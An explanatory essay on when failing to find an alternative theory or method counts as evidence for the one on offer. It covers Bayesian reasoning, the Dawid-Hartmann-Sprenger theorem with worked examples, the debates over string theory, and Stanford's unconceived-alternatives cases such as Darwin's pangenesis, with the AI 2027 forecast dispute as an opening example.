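# Inferring That a Method Is Correct Because No Alternative Is Known

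## What does it mean to favour a method because nothing else is known?

People often trust a theory, a method or a forecast because they have looked for an alternative and found none. A physicist may believe a theory that can't yet be tested because decades of work have produced no rival. An engineer may keep using one technique because every attempt at another has failed. The remaining option is then "the only game in town", as the philosopher Jerry Fodor said of computational theories of the mind. How much trust, if any, a failed search justifies is a question for probability theory and the philosophy of science. It also matters in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because researchers must often choose a method years before anyone can test it.

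In April 2025, for example, the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, published a model of when a company would first build a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, objected that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little theory or data behind it. The forecasters admitted some errors in their *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* but defended using the model. "The alternative to modeling is vibes", they wrote. One of them, Eli Lifland, added that even flawed quantitative models are worth consulting because doing so is "better than the other options available".

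Lifland's claim is a careful one, and it does not include the claim that the model is right. But it is a short slide from "nobody has a better forecast" to "so this forecast is probably about right". Call the option on the table the default, and call any different option that would meet the same requirements and fit the same evidence an alternative. The slide then has these steps:

1. The default meets the requirements and fits the evidence so far.
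2. Competent people have looked hard for an alternative.
3. They have not found one.
4. So there are probably few alternatives, or none.
5. So the default is more likely to be correct than it seemed before anyone looked.

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) named this reasoning and proved a theorem about when it works. They point out that the name comes from the premise that nobody has found an alternative, and they do not conclude that none exists. There may always be an unconceived alternative, one that nobody has thought of yet.

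Step 5 follows from step 4 because a theory with fewer alternatives has better odds of being correct. Scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory out of all those that fit their data, and Dawid and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's early model of the atom as a theory that was fruitful but wrong. If researchers picked blindly from ten theories that fit equally well, only one of them right, they would have one chance in ten of picking it. With two such theories, they would have one chance in two. Dawid and colleagues require only that a correct theory agree with all observations, past and future, since one can always invent further theories that make identical predictions. Similarly, a forecast is correct if events turn out roughly as predicted, and a method is correct if it does the job its users need done.

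### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who points out that nothing else is known may want to establish that the default is correct, that it is the best available, or that it is the thing to work on or act on. These conclusions need different support. Showing that the default is the best available means comparing it with the other options people can name. If they can name none, it is trivially the best available, even if it is bad. Showing that it is correct requires some link between the failure to find an alternative and how the world is, which steps 4 and 5 are meant to provide. Whether to act on it depends on what is at stake, including what happens if one does nothing.

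Suppose you come home without your house key. You have one old key in your pocket, and you think there is a one in ten chance that it opens the back door. A locksmith would take an hour, and trying the key takes ten seconds, so it is worth trying even though you believe it won't work. Now suppose the lock is fragile and the wrong key would probably jam it. The old key is still the only one you have, and it is as likely to fit as before, but you would do better to call the locksmith.

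Lifland's own example is a student considering law school. The student might think there is a 10% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will arrive before graduation. If it did, the student would regret enrolling, but 10% may be low enough that enrolling is still the right choice. Lifland adds that refusing to forecast doesn't avoid the problem, because a student who ignores AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away. This is a good argument for using some forecast, but it doesn't settle how much anyone should believe the particular forecast on offer.

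### When finding nothing is evidence

To say how much a failed search should change a belief, one needs a little probability theory. The prior probability of a hypothesis is the probability a person gives it before making an observation, and the posterior is the probability after. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and an observation E, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

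In words, an observation raises the probability of a hypothesis if the hypothesis made that observation more likely than it would otherwise have been.

Suppose you have lost your passport and think there is a 50% chance that it is in the bedroom. If you never look there, you won't see it whether or not it is there, so the probability stays at 50%. Now suppose you search the room with a 90% chance of finding the passport if it is there. Finding nothing has probability 0.1 if the passport is in the room and 1 if it is elsewhere, so an empty search lowers the probability that it is there to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If you only glanced from the doorway, with a 20% chance of spotting it if it was there, seeing nothing would lower the probability only to about 44%.

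The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" holds for the room nobody searched but not for the other two cases. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, reaches the same result in general form. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is evidence that no bear has visited, provided that somebody looked and that a bear makes tracks more likely. Stephens adds that the inference depends on everything else one knows. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, the clean snow is no evidence. Similarly, where journals reject unorthodox proposals or funders will not pay for them, people may have thought of alternatives that never appeared in the literature.

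Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* that the probability you give a hypothesis before looking must equal the average of the probabilities you would give it after each possible result, weighted by how likely you think each result is. Anyone who would lose confidence in the default on seeing an alternative must therefore gain some confidence when a search for one fails. The gain can be tiny if the search was unlikely to succeed. Suppose you give the default 60% and would drop to 30% if an alternative turned up. If you thought the search had an even chance of finding one, its failure should take you to 90%, because 60 is the average of 30 and 90. If you gave the search only a 5% chance, its failure should take you to just under 62%. When a problem is hard, that chance is low however many alternatives exist, which is the main complication in the theorem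 of Dawid and colleagues.

Geologists and palaeontologists have been dealing with this for a long time, and Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, collects some of their cases. Palaeontologists thought that the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period, since they had no later fossils of it. In 1938 somebody caught a live one off South Africa. Fossils form rarely, so the gap in the record was weak evidence. The geologist Dugald Bell had a much better case in 1897, when he argued that the sea had not covered a certain stretch of land in the ice age: a sea would have left traces in countless places, and geologists had found hardly any. (A colleague had credited Bell two years earlier with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.)

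Brewer also defends arguments from absence where nobody should strongly expect to find evidence. Geologists disagree about when the plates of the Earth's crust began to move. Many think that certain rocks, such as blueschist, form only where one plate slides beneath another, and they find no blueschist from before about a billion years ago. Erosion or a hotter Earth may have destroyed it. Brewer holds that geologists are still right to treat the gap as evidence, because this gives them something to investigate, such as whether erosion wears away different rocks at different rates. That seems a sound reason for what philosophers call pursuit, working on an idea because it is worth exploring, whether or not one believes it. It does not make a late start for plate movement more probable.

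Stephens notes that, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis can also gain support and remain unlikely. A failed search for alternatives that doubles the probability of the default from 2% to 4% is real evidence, but the default is still almost certainly wrong.

### Three related arguments

The no-alternatives argument is easy to confuse with some better-known arguments. John Locke described the closest of these in 1690 and called it *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, or appeal to ignorance. The speaker requires an opponent "to admit what they allege as a proof, or to assign a better". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, Locke meant a comparative ignorance, in which the opponent may well have evidence but none that is better. Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to Locke's form in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* when he remarks that nobody had offered another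 attempt at the forecast that could reasonably be called better. Modern textbooks use the name for a cruder inference, that a claim is true because there is no evidence against it.

Both versions leave out how thoroughly anyone searched for an alternative. Locke's opponent may have had five minutes to think. Stephens describes how the philosopher Douglas Walton repaired such arguments by adding a premise. Here, the premise would be that if there were an alternative, somebody would have found it by now. This is the premise to check whenever someone calls an option the only game in town. It is rarely certain, but it need not be. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat these arguments as matters of probability and conclude that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

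Inference to the best explanation, or abduction, means comparing several explanations of the same facts and concluding that the best one is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of a person who walks into the kitchen in the morning and finds a dirty plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton. A housemate's midnight snack explains this better than a hungry burglar does, so the person infers the snack. The person chooses between the explanations on merits such as simplicity. In the no-alternatives argument, the default has no known rival, and the evidence is that the people who searched for one didn't find it. The two arguments overlap when only one explanation seems satisfactory. When the physicist J. J. Thomson inferred that cathode rays consist of charged particles, he wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion". Dawid and colleagues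 suggest that some inferences to the best explanation are no-alternatives arguments of this kind, in which "best" means "the only satisfactory one".

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be merely "the best of a bad lot". Davey replies in *There Are No Bad Lots* that this objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of inference to the best explanation. Davey may be right, but the objection still applies to anyone who concludes that an option is correct just because it is the best available. That conclusion also requires some reason to think the available options are good, and the fact that one of them is the best does not provide it.

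Proof by elimination is stricter than either. One lists every possibility, rules out all but one and accepts what is left. If a lamp can fail only because of the bulb, the fuse or the switch, and the fuse and the switch are fine, then the bulb is dead. The conclusion is certain if the list is complete, and much weaker if it is not. The *Port-Royal Logic*, a seventeenth-century French textbook, called the mistake of overlooking an alternative "imperfect enumeration". The course notes *The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2022) quote the physicist Pierre Duhem, who doubted whether physicists could ever avoid this mistake: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" The philosopher Kyle Stanford, whose work the notes summarise, sets a more modest condition, that one should be reasonably sure of having considered all the likely or plausible alternatives before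 trusting an elimination.

You can complete any list of possibilities by adding "something else", but nobody can test that entry to rule it out. Mathematicians can sometimes do without it. For example, every whole number is either even or odd. In most other fields people can't, so they offer a failed search for alternatives in place of a complete list. That search can at most raise the probability that the default method is correct.

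### What counts as one option

All of this assumes that we can tell when two options are distinct. If every small change to a theory made a new theory, no search for alternatives would ever fail. Dawid and colleagues largely let the scientists concerned decide what counts as a separate theory, within two limits. Theories that make exactly the same predictions count as one. So do theories that differ only in a detail, such as the value of a parameter, because inventing a new mechanism is much harder than adjusting an old one.

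Their main example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists use to explain how elementary particles can have mass. From the 1980s on, particle physicists believed that nothing else could account for the data, so they confidently expected the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to produce evidence of it. They had no such confidence in any specific version of the mechanism, because each had many known rivals. The mechanism might have involved one field or several, and the Higgs particle might have been elementary or made of smaller parts.

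Suppose a failed search for alternatives has raised the probability of a broad principle to 90%. If the principle comes in ten equally likely and mutually exclusive versions, each version has a probability of 9%. A broader principle is safer to believe because it rules out less, but that also makes it less useful as a guide to what to expect or build.

The *AI 2027* forecasters defended their work at both levels. With their remark about vibes, they defend modelling in general against unaided intuition, and few options are known at that level. But a particular date for the superhuman coder depends on a particular curve, and the forecasters agree with titotal that one can draw many different lines through the past data and get different conclusions. Someone could accept their whole case for modelling and still have little reason to believe the date.

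## When does a failed search for alternatives count as evidence?

String theorists trust their broad approach partly because they know of no alternative, as do forecasters who defend modelling in general. General relativity describes gravity very successfully, and the standard model of particle physics does the same for the other three fundamental forces, but the calculations break down when physicists treat gravity with the methods of particle physics. String theorists avoid this problem by replacing point-like particles with tiny extended strings. In *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, Wolf (2023) reports good reasons to think that this is the only way to cover all four forces while keeping the principles that have worked so well in particle physics.

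Nobody has yet found a way to test string theory directly, but Joe Polchinski, a prominent string theorist, put the probability that it is correct at 98.5%. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, quotes that figure with an exclamation mark. Rovelli works on a rival theory, loop quantum gravity, so he is not a neutral judge, but Wolf also notes that physicists in other fields are much more cautious about string theory than string theorists are. We can use the theorem of Dawid and colleagues to work out what a failed search for alternatives would have to be like to justify so much confidence.

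### The theorem

String theory does not predict that physicists will fail to think of other theories, so a failed search can support it only indirectly. Hartmann (2016), in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, compares this to the link between yellow fingers and heart disease. Smoking causes both, so yellow fingers give a doctor some reason to worry about a patient's heart, even though they do not harm it. In the theorem, the number of alternatives plays the role of smoking. If there are few, a search is more likely to fail and the known theory is more likely to be correct.

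Dawid and colleagues use four variables:

- T: the default is correct, in the sense that it fits all past and future observations.
- Y: the number of alternatives, including any that nobody has thought of.
- D: problem difficulty, which covers everything that makes alternatives hard to find apart from how many there are, such as the searchers' skill and tools.
- F: the search for alternatives has failed.

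They connect these in a network, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. Arrows run from Y to both T and F. Another runs from D to F, because a search can also fail when the problem is hard. No arrow joins T and F, so learning that a search failed can change the probability of T only by changing one's beliefs about Y.

The theorem needs five assumptions, which in plain words are these:

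- A1. If you already knew how many alternatives there were, hearing that the search had failed would tell you nothing more about whether the default is correct.
- A2. Problem difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent, so learning one tells you nothing about the other.
- A3. At a given difficulty, having more alternatives never makes a search more likely to fail. For a given number of alternatives, greater difficulty never makes it less likely to fail.
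- A4. Having more alternatives never makes the default more likely to be correct.
- A5. You are unsure between at least two numbers of alternatives, and with the smaller number both a failed search and a correct default are more likely.

From these assumptions it follows that P(T | F) is greater than P(T). To see why, write y(k) for the probability that there are exactly k alternatives. Write t(k) for the probability that the default is correct if there are k, and f(k) for the probability that the search fails if there are k, averaged over the levels of difficulty. By A1 and A2, the probability that the default is correct and the search fails is the sum of y(k) × t(k) × f(k) over all values of k. Subtract P(T) × P(F), collect the terms into pairs of numbers i and k with i smaller than k, and divide by P(F). The result is:

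P(T | F) − P(T) = [sum over pairs of y(i) × y(k) × (t(i) − t(k)) × (f(i) − f(k))] / P(F)

By A4, t(i) is never smaller than t(k), and by A3, f(i) is never smaller than f(k), so no pair contributes a negative amount. By A5, at least one pair contributes a positive amount, so the sum is positive.

Dawid and colleagues call A1 and A2 "eminently sensible". One can doubt A2, because a problem with very strict requirements may have few solutions and also be hard to solve. This matters little, since Frederik Herzberg has proved a more general version of the theorem without assuming A2, and the proof above needs only that, averaged over difficulty, a search is more likely to fail when there are fewer alternatives.

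A more familiar objection is that people can always invent further theories to fit a finite set of data, so that every theory has infinitely many alternatives. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Dawid and colleagues answer it by treating "infinitely many" as one more possible value of Y, for which a correct default and a failed search are no more likely than for any finite number. The same proof then goes through for a person who meets the other assumptions and gives "infinitely many" a probability below 1. Only someone who is certain that the number is infinite escapes, because no failed search could change that person's mind about Y. (Strictly, as Hartmann points out, certainty about any fixed number has the same effect.)

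A sceptic can concede this, however, and still give the default a very low probability. For example, a sceptic might give a 99% probability to there being infinitely many alternatives and 1% to there being none. This person might also think that the default is sure to be wrong in the first case and 90% likely to be right in the second, and that a search has a 50% chance of finding no alternatives when there are infinitely many. A failed search then raises the probability of the default only from 0.9% to 1.8%.

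### A worked example

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that the default has no alternatives and a 70% chance that it has five. If there are none, you give the default a 0.9 probability of being correct, rather than 1, because the requirements that rule out everything else might be mistaken. If there are five, you give it 0.2, slightly more than the one-in-six chance of a random pick. Before you hear of any search, the probability that the default is correct is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

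Now suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are no alternatives, the search will certainly fail. If there are five, it misses all of them with probability 0.1 when the problem is easy and 0.8 when it is hard, or 0.45 on average. The overall chance of a failed search is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.615.

When you learn that the search failed, the probability that there are no alternatives rises from 0.30 to 0.49 (0.3 / 0.615). The probability that the default is correct rises to 0.54 (0.49 × 0.9 + 0.51 × 0.2). The expected number of alternatives falls from 3.5 to about 2.6.

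The result depends heavily on how good the search was. The table compares this search with a weaker and a more thorough one. Before any search, the probability is 0.41 for the default and 0.50 for "the problem is hard".

| Search | Chance of missing all five, easy problem | Chance of missing all five, hard problem | Default correct, after failure | Problem hard, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
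| Weak | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Thorough | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The weak search would almost certainly have failed whether or not alternatives existed, so its failure is almost no evidence that there are none. People who report only that "nobody has found anything else" leave out the two most important columns. In this example, even a perfect search could not raise the probability that the default is correct above 0.9, because that is the probability you assign to it being correct if it has no alternatives.

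These figures may also slightly overstate how much a failed search supports the default. Dawid and colleagues count the scientists' cleverness as part of problem difficulty, and they take it as clear that difficulty has no direct influence on whether the default is correct. But cleverer scientists are presumably also better at choosing the right theory. If so, a failed search is weak evidence that the searchers are not very good, and hence that their default is wrong. Suppose that when there are five alternatives, the default has a 0.3 chance of being correct if the problem is easy for these scientists and a 0.1 chance if it is hard. The moderate search then raises the probability of the default to 0.50 instead of 0.54, which makes the increase about a third smaller.

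### When the problem is too hard for the searchers

After the moderate search fails, the default gains 13 percentage points and "the problem is hard" gains 20. Dawid and colleagues warn that a failed search may support the default but lend more support to the idea that the problem is too complicated for present-day science. To use the argument well, one would have to show that the failure supports the default more than it supports this other explanation. They admit that this is hard to prove in general because it depends on the numbers each person puts in.

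In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) describes the competing explanation for a failed search as the hypothesis that scientists "have not been diligent or clever enough" to find the alternatives that exist. An observer who initially thinks this quite likely, and thinks it unlikely that alternatives are few, will mostly conclude from a failed search that the scientists did not search well enough. Dawid therefore accepts that a failed search alone cannot give a theory significant support.

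It helps a great deal to find out separately how hard the problem is. In the example with the moderate search, the default has a probability of 0.77 if you learn from another source that the problem was easy. If you learn that it was hard, the probability is 0.44, barely above the 0.41 you started with.

Quantum gravity looks like a hard problem. Present experiments are far from able to detect the effects that would distinguish the theories, and nobody fully understands string theory itself. A physicist who accepts this should expect the search for alternatives to fail for a long time even if several exist, so its failure is only weak evidence that there are none.

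### How large is the effect?

In the two-case example, the formula has only one pair of numbers in it, so one can see where the 13 points come from:

0.3 × 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.45) / 0.615 = 0.13

The product shrinks towards zero if you are nearly sure beforehand how many alternatives there are, or if the search would probably have failed anyway. The theorem guarantees only that the product stays above zero. This is the main objection in Menon's *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2018), which argues that the theorem cannot guarantee more than a negligible increase in confidence. Dawid wanted to show that physicists can have substantial confidence in a theory before they test it, and a negligible increase is not enough for that.

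Suppose that in the example you put the chance of there being no alternatives at 2% instead of 30%, and change nothing else. The moderate search then moves the default from 0.21 to 0.23. The search has a large effect only if you start with a fair amount of belief that alternatives are scarce, and Menon holds that this requires tuning the prior probabilities implausibly. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that one can plausibly assume the necessary priors in a successful research field.

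Both seem partly right. The theorem alone does not make a failed search important, and a prior of 30% is not absurd for a field in which untested theories have usually turned out well. But if the prior is based on the field's success, that success also accounts for much of the final confidence. Suppose the field's record is good enough that you start with an 80% probability that no alternatives exist. The failed search then raises the probability of the default by only 7 points, from 76% to 83%.

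### Using the record of similar theories

Dawid and colleagues sketch a way to set the prior, which they call the meta-inductive argument. It is hard to find a theory that correctly predicts new results rather than only fitting existing data. If scientists in a field keep finding such theories, there were probably few other theories they could have picked by mistake. For a new theory in that field, one can then base the prior on the estimated number of alternatives to the earlier theories. Statisticians do something similar in empirical Bayes, where they base a prior on past data. Dawid and colleagues present the argument as an informal and partial justification.

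Dawid points out that the record can also help with the problem of difficulty. If scientists failed to find alternatives to their earlier theories only because they were not clever enough, many of those theories should have failed experimental tests. A run of successes suggests that there were few alternatives to find.

The moderate search left the default with a probability of 0.54 and "hard" with 0.70. An earlier theory in the same field might have had the same number of alternatives, and nobody might have found a rival to it either. If that theory later passed its tests, the probability of the new default rises to 0.77 and that of "hard" drops to 0.57. If it failed them, the probability of the new default falls to 0.27. One result from a comparable theory therefore changes the default's probability more than the whole search did.

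It is hard to establish which past theories are "truly comparable". Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, accepts the basic idea of learning from history but points out that doing it properly would take a lot of work. One would have to show that the lack of alternatives was a main reason scientists trusted the earlier theories, and then count the failures as well as the successes. Otherwise it is easy to pick the cases that suit one's conclusion. Several research traditions also usually exist side by side, and it is often unclear which one a new theory belongs to. Dawid's best example of a success is the Higgs mechanism, while Kyle Stanford reads the wider history of science as a long series of overlooked alternatives.

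The standard model is the obvious comparison for string theory. String theorists took over many of its principles, and experimenters have confirmed all its major components. Dawid concedes that the comparison is "particularly tricky", because string theory is much more difficult and physicists understand it less well. Wolf reports another objection, that any successor to the standard model must reproduce its successes anyway, so treating them as a further reason to trust the successor counts them twice. According to Wolf, Dawid answers that neither theory predicts that theories built on these principles tend to succeed, so this tendency can serve as separate evidence. That answers the double-counting objection, but it doesn't settle whether a record of success at the scales accelerators can reach carries over to much smaller scales.

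Rovelli thinks string theory's own record is bad. String theorists at various times expected a negative cosmological constant (a number that affects how the universe expands), changes in the law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, black holes at the CERN laboratory, and new "supersymmetric" particles within reach of its Large Hadron Collider. None of this came true. The theory is flexible enough to survive each failure, but Rovelli points out that under Bayes' rule each one must lower its probability, since a success would have raised it. Wolf does not think these difficulties are fatal, and physicists still dispute what the theory implies about the cosmological constant. Still, anyone who cites the success of the standard model in favour of string theory should count these results too.

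### Unexpected explanations

Dawid gives another argument that alternatives are scarce. Scientists sometimes develop a theory to solve one problem and then discover that it solves others, which he takes as a sign that few other theories are possible. If far more theories were possible than the field has open problems, there would be no reason to expect a theory designed for one problem to solve any of the rest. If only a few were possible, each would have to solve several problems on average, and if only one were possible, it would have to solve them all.

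String theorists can point to several cases. When they treat particles as strings, one way a string can vibrate turns out to be the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. They can also explain the entropy, a measure of disorder, of certain black holes by counting the possible states of the strings. Dawid thinks such results matter especially here because they suggest that physicists understand the subject well enough to find real connections. That would ease a possible worry that physicists don't understand it well enough to judge what alternatives there could be.

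Dawid also sees the weakness of the argument from unexpected explanation. The problems that a theory unexpectedly explains may be connected at some deeper level that has nothing to do with that theory, in which case a different theory would explain them all just as well. Oriti replies that the only way to find out is to build other theories that share the deeper principle and see whether they explain the same things. That seems correct, and it means the argument is much stronger after a serious attempt to build alternatives.

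According to Wolf, at least two of these three arguments must hold before a theory gains significant support, because each has misled scientists when they relied on it alone. Wolf applies them to cosmic inflation, the theory that the universe expanded enormously in its first moments. Inflation has explained several things its inventors did not set out to explain. But cosmologists are still working out how good its alternatives are, so Wolf thinks it is too early to argue from a lack of good ones. The record of similar theories also adds little support, because Wolf finds that argument most convincing when well-tested theories would be inconsistent without the new one, and inflation is attractive mainly because it would explain a lot. Wolf concludes that these arguments do not yet make a compelling case for believing inflation. This result counts in favor of Dawid's method because it shows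 that the method can give a negative answer for a popular theory.

### Does the theorem assume what it sets out to prove?

In *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, Philippe van Basshuysen (2015) objects that the theorem begs the question. Empiricists who hold that only observations of the things a theory describes can support it have no reason to accept A4 and A5, which make the probability of the default depend on how many alternatives it has. Dawid and colleagues base that link on the fact that scientists can pick the wrong theory. Van Basshuysen answers that scientists reached the default for particular reasons, not by a random draw, and that the number of other theories doesn't change how good those reasons are.

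One might reply that scientists tend to choose well, so their choice of this theory counts in its favour. Van Basshuysen calls this an argument from authority, which already relies on the kind of evidence that the empiricist rejects. One might instead give every possible theory an equal chance, but van Basshuysen finds it hard to justify treating a theory people have studied for years the same as theories nobody has thought of.

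The charge is logically fair. The theorem shows what follows from its assumptions but gives no reason to accept them. But rejecting the link between alternatives and correctness would make ordinary predictions hard to justify too. Dawid points out that everyone who relies on a well-tested theory to predict something new makes a similar assumption. If countless other theories fitted the past data equally well but made different predictions, there would be no reason to expect this theory's predictions to be right. An empiricist who trusts an engineer's calculations about a new bridge already assumes that there are few such rivals.

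Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample, but it fails because it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose there are ten equally likely theories, five of which imply some background principle. If one of those five is ruled out, Bayes' rule gives each of the nine remaining theories a probability of 1/9. Four of them imply the principle, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 4/9. Van Basshuysen argues that this fall should also lower the probabilities of those four theories, and ends up giving each slightly less than its original 1/10. But the fall is already included in the 1/9 figures, since four of them add up to 4/9.

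Whether a theory becomes more probable when it has fewer alternatives depends on why there are fewer. If experimenters refute four theories that share a central principle with the default theory, the default has four fewer alternatives but may still be less probable than before, because the results may count against the shared principle.

### Who decides what counts as an alternative?

An alternative has to meet the same requirements as the default, so anyone can reduce the number of alternatives by adding requirements. Rovelli makes this point against string theory by noting that physicists who work on loop quantum gravity also call their theory the only game in town, and that they are right under their own assumptions. He adds that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions. Hartmann agrees that the two camps set different requirements, and says that the argument can convince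 only people who accept the same data and requirements.

In the worked example, doubt about the requirements affects the 0.9, the probability that the default is correct if it has no alternatives. If you give the requirements only an even chance of being right and lower this figure to 0.5, the default's probability starts at 0.29, the failed moderate search raises it to 0.35, and no search could raise it above 0.5. For string theory, the requirements include the assumption that the principles of particle physics still hold at scales far smaller than anyone has examined. Wolf notes that these principles may need changing, or that others may come into play. To reach Polchinski's 98.5% this way, a physicist would need to be almost certain both that the principles hold there unchanged and that no others come into play, and that nobody has missed an alternative that obeys them. The evidence described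 here seems far too weak for that.

In Bayesian usage, evidence "confirms" a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all. Rovelli complains that some string theorists took the word in its ordinary sense and were pleased to learn that their theory had plenty of confirmation. Dawid replies that support without experimental tests has never been conclusive in any field of science, and that only strong tests of that kind can settle the matter. Rovelli also argues that ranking theories by probability isn't enough, because people entrust their lives to classical mechanics and no sensible person would do the same with a prediction of string theory. His argument concerns when it is safe to rely on a theory, and it doesn't show that a failed search for alternatives leaves the theory's probability unchanged.

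Oriti, who also works on quantum gravity, disputes the premise that physicists have searched and found nothing. Oriti argues that a scientific community has practically never come up with only one idea. Usually several ideas exist, and scientists dismiss most of them because they are undeveloped or lack some feature that the leading theory happens to have. This comparison is unfair to newer theories, because a large programme with decades of work behind it will have more results to show than a small one. Oriti asks whether each should be judged by its progress relative to the time, people and money it has had. On this view, nobody should conclude that string theory has no serious rival until someone has paid to develop rivals far enough for a meaningful comparison.

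Oriti also says that the argument is harmful. Scientists reach a consensus by other means, then cite the absence of competitors as an additional reason for it. This discourages people from developing competitors, which strengthens the consensus further. Oriti recommends building as many alternatives as possible, especially when experiments are rare. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, Dawid (2020) replies to critics that taking this kind of support seriously is a reason to pursue alternative research programmes, not to suppress them. The worked example is consistent with this. A weak search that fails leaves the default at 0.42, while a thorough one that fails raises it to 0.76. People who believe in the default therefore have a reason to support a thorough search, as long as they accept that it may find an alternative.

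Another of Oriti's objections is less convincing. The first explanation of a new phenomenon has no rivals for a short while. Oriti says that, on the no-alternatives argument, it becomes less credible as soon as others propose rivals, before anyone has tested anything, and that this seems wrong. But the arrival of rivals should change very little if everybody expected them, and discovering several should lower people's confidence if they had good reason to think there were none.

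### What makes a search informative

A failed search for alternatives is stronger evidence the more likely it was to find one if one existed. That likelihood depends partly on how much effort went into the search itself. Dawid and colleagues have in mind scientists who looked for alternatives with "considerable energy and for a long time". A physicist who has spent thirty years developing string theory might come across a rival, but that is not the same as spending thirty years looking for one. Many of the working hours that people cite to show how hard the field has tried were spent developing the default theory.

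It also matters whether the searchers work independently. Suppose ten teams look for alternatives, each with the same chances as the moderate search, and all ten fail. If the teams' results are independent given the difficulty of the problem, the default's probability rises to 0.82. If every team overlooks the same things, ten failures are no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.54. Real communities fall in between. Physicists who learned from the same textbooks and accept the same requirements will tend to miss the same ideas, so adding more of them helps less than bringing in a few people with different training.

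The strength of the evidence from a failed search also depends on what people gain by finding a rival. Dawid mentions that a young physicist may choose the most popular theory because it offers the best job prospects, or a neglected one because it offers a chance to lead. Oriti believes that modern science, with its rigid funding systems and large, strictly hierarchical projects, mostly encourages the first choice, and that it has become worse at exploring alternatives even as it has grown. If that is right, the number of scientists in a field is a poor measure of how hard the field has searched. The absence of a rival is stronger evidence where finding one would make the discoverer famous and established people could not easily block it.

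Finally, the searchers have to be able to recognise an alternative when they see one. Suppose that in the moderate search they dismiss half of the alternatives they find, which halves their chance of reporting one. The failed search then raises the probability of the default only to 0.46 instead of 0.54. Someone trying a different key in a lock knows within seconds whether it works, but a physicist with a half-developed theory of quantum gravity may need decades to find out whether it meets the requirements, and colleagues may dismiss it long before then.

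Hartmann says that anyone who uses the argument needs evidence that scientists would find an alternative if there were one. The best evidence would come from problems that turned out to have more than one solution. One could take several from the same field and see how long people took to find the second solution after the first. If it usually took fifty years, thirty years without an alternative to string theory would be weak evidence that there is none.

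## How often has the only known explanation in science been wrong?

Hartmann's test needs problems that turned out to have a second solution, and Kyle Stanford has collected many of them. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence already supported well and that later scientists accepted. Mizrahi's *Historical Inductions* quotes Stanford's list of eight such histories. For example, chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and later by oxygen. Doctors blamed disease on an imbalance of bodily fluids, then on bad air, and finally on germs. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too, at least when they theorise about what nature is fundamentally made of.

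The pessimistic induction is an older argument that most successful theories of the past were false, so ours probably are too. One can answer that modern theories have passed many more tests. That answer works less well against Stanford's argument, which is about theorists. As Novick and Scholl explain in *Presume It Not*, current theories may be more successful than past ones, but Stanford thinks the people who devise them are as limited as their predecessors.

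### Darwin's theory of heredity

Stanford's most detailed case is heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed a theory called pangenesis, in which every cell sheds tiny particles he called gemmules. He thought gemmules circulated through the body, multiplied by dividing, and collected in the reproductive organs, from which they passed to the offspring and directed its growth. The theory explained why children resemble their parents and why some animals can regrow a lost limb. It also explained how a trait could skip generations, since gemmules could lie dormant, and how parents could pass on changes they had acquired during their lives, which Darwin believed they did.

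In pangenesis, the parent's body causes the child's traits. Darwin overlooked the possibility that both bodies have a common cause, a hereditary material that passes down the generations and shapes each body. A mother and daughter would then both have brown eyes because they carry some of the same material, and the mother's eyes would contribute nothing. Modern genetics is a theory of this kind. Stanford argues that such a theory could have explained Darwin's evidence equally well.

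Darwin had trouble with the idea even when somebody handed it to him. In 1875 his cousin Francis Galton sent him an essay which proposed that a fertilised egg contains a stock of "germs". A few develop into the body and are then more or less spent, while the rest pass to the next generation unchanged. Darwin, in *To Francis Galton*, replied that the essay was "excessively difficult to understand" and that he could only guess at where they disagreed. He asked where Galton's theory put all the gemmules in a male animal's sperm, a question that makes most sense if one already believes in gemmules. (Galton was partly to blame, having left many of his terms undefined.)

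Galton was also overconfident. At about the same time, he wrote to Darwin that the true theory must "certainly" rest on organic germs and that only the details remained open. But he assumed that these hereditary particles grow into the parts of the body, and did not consider that they might affect the body without turning into its parts.

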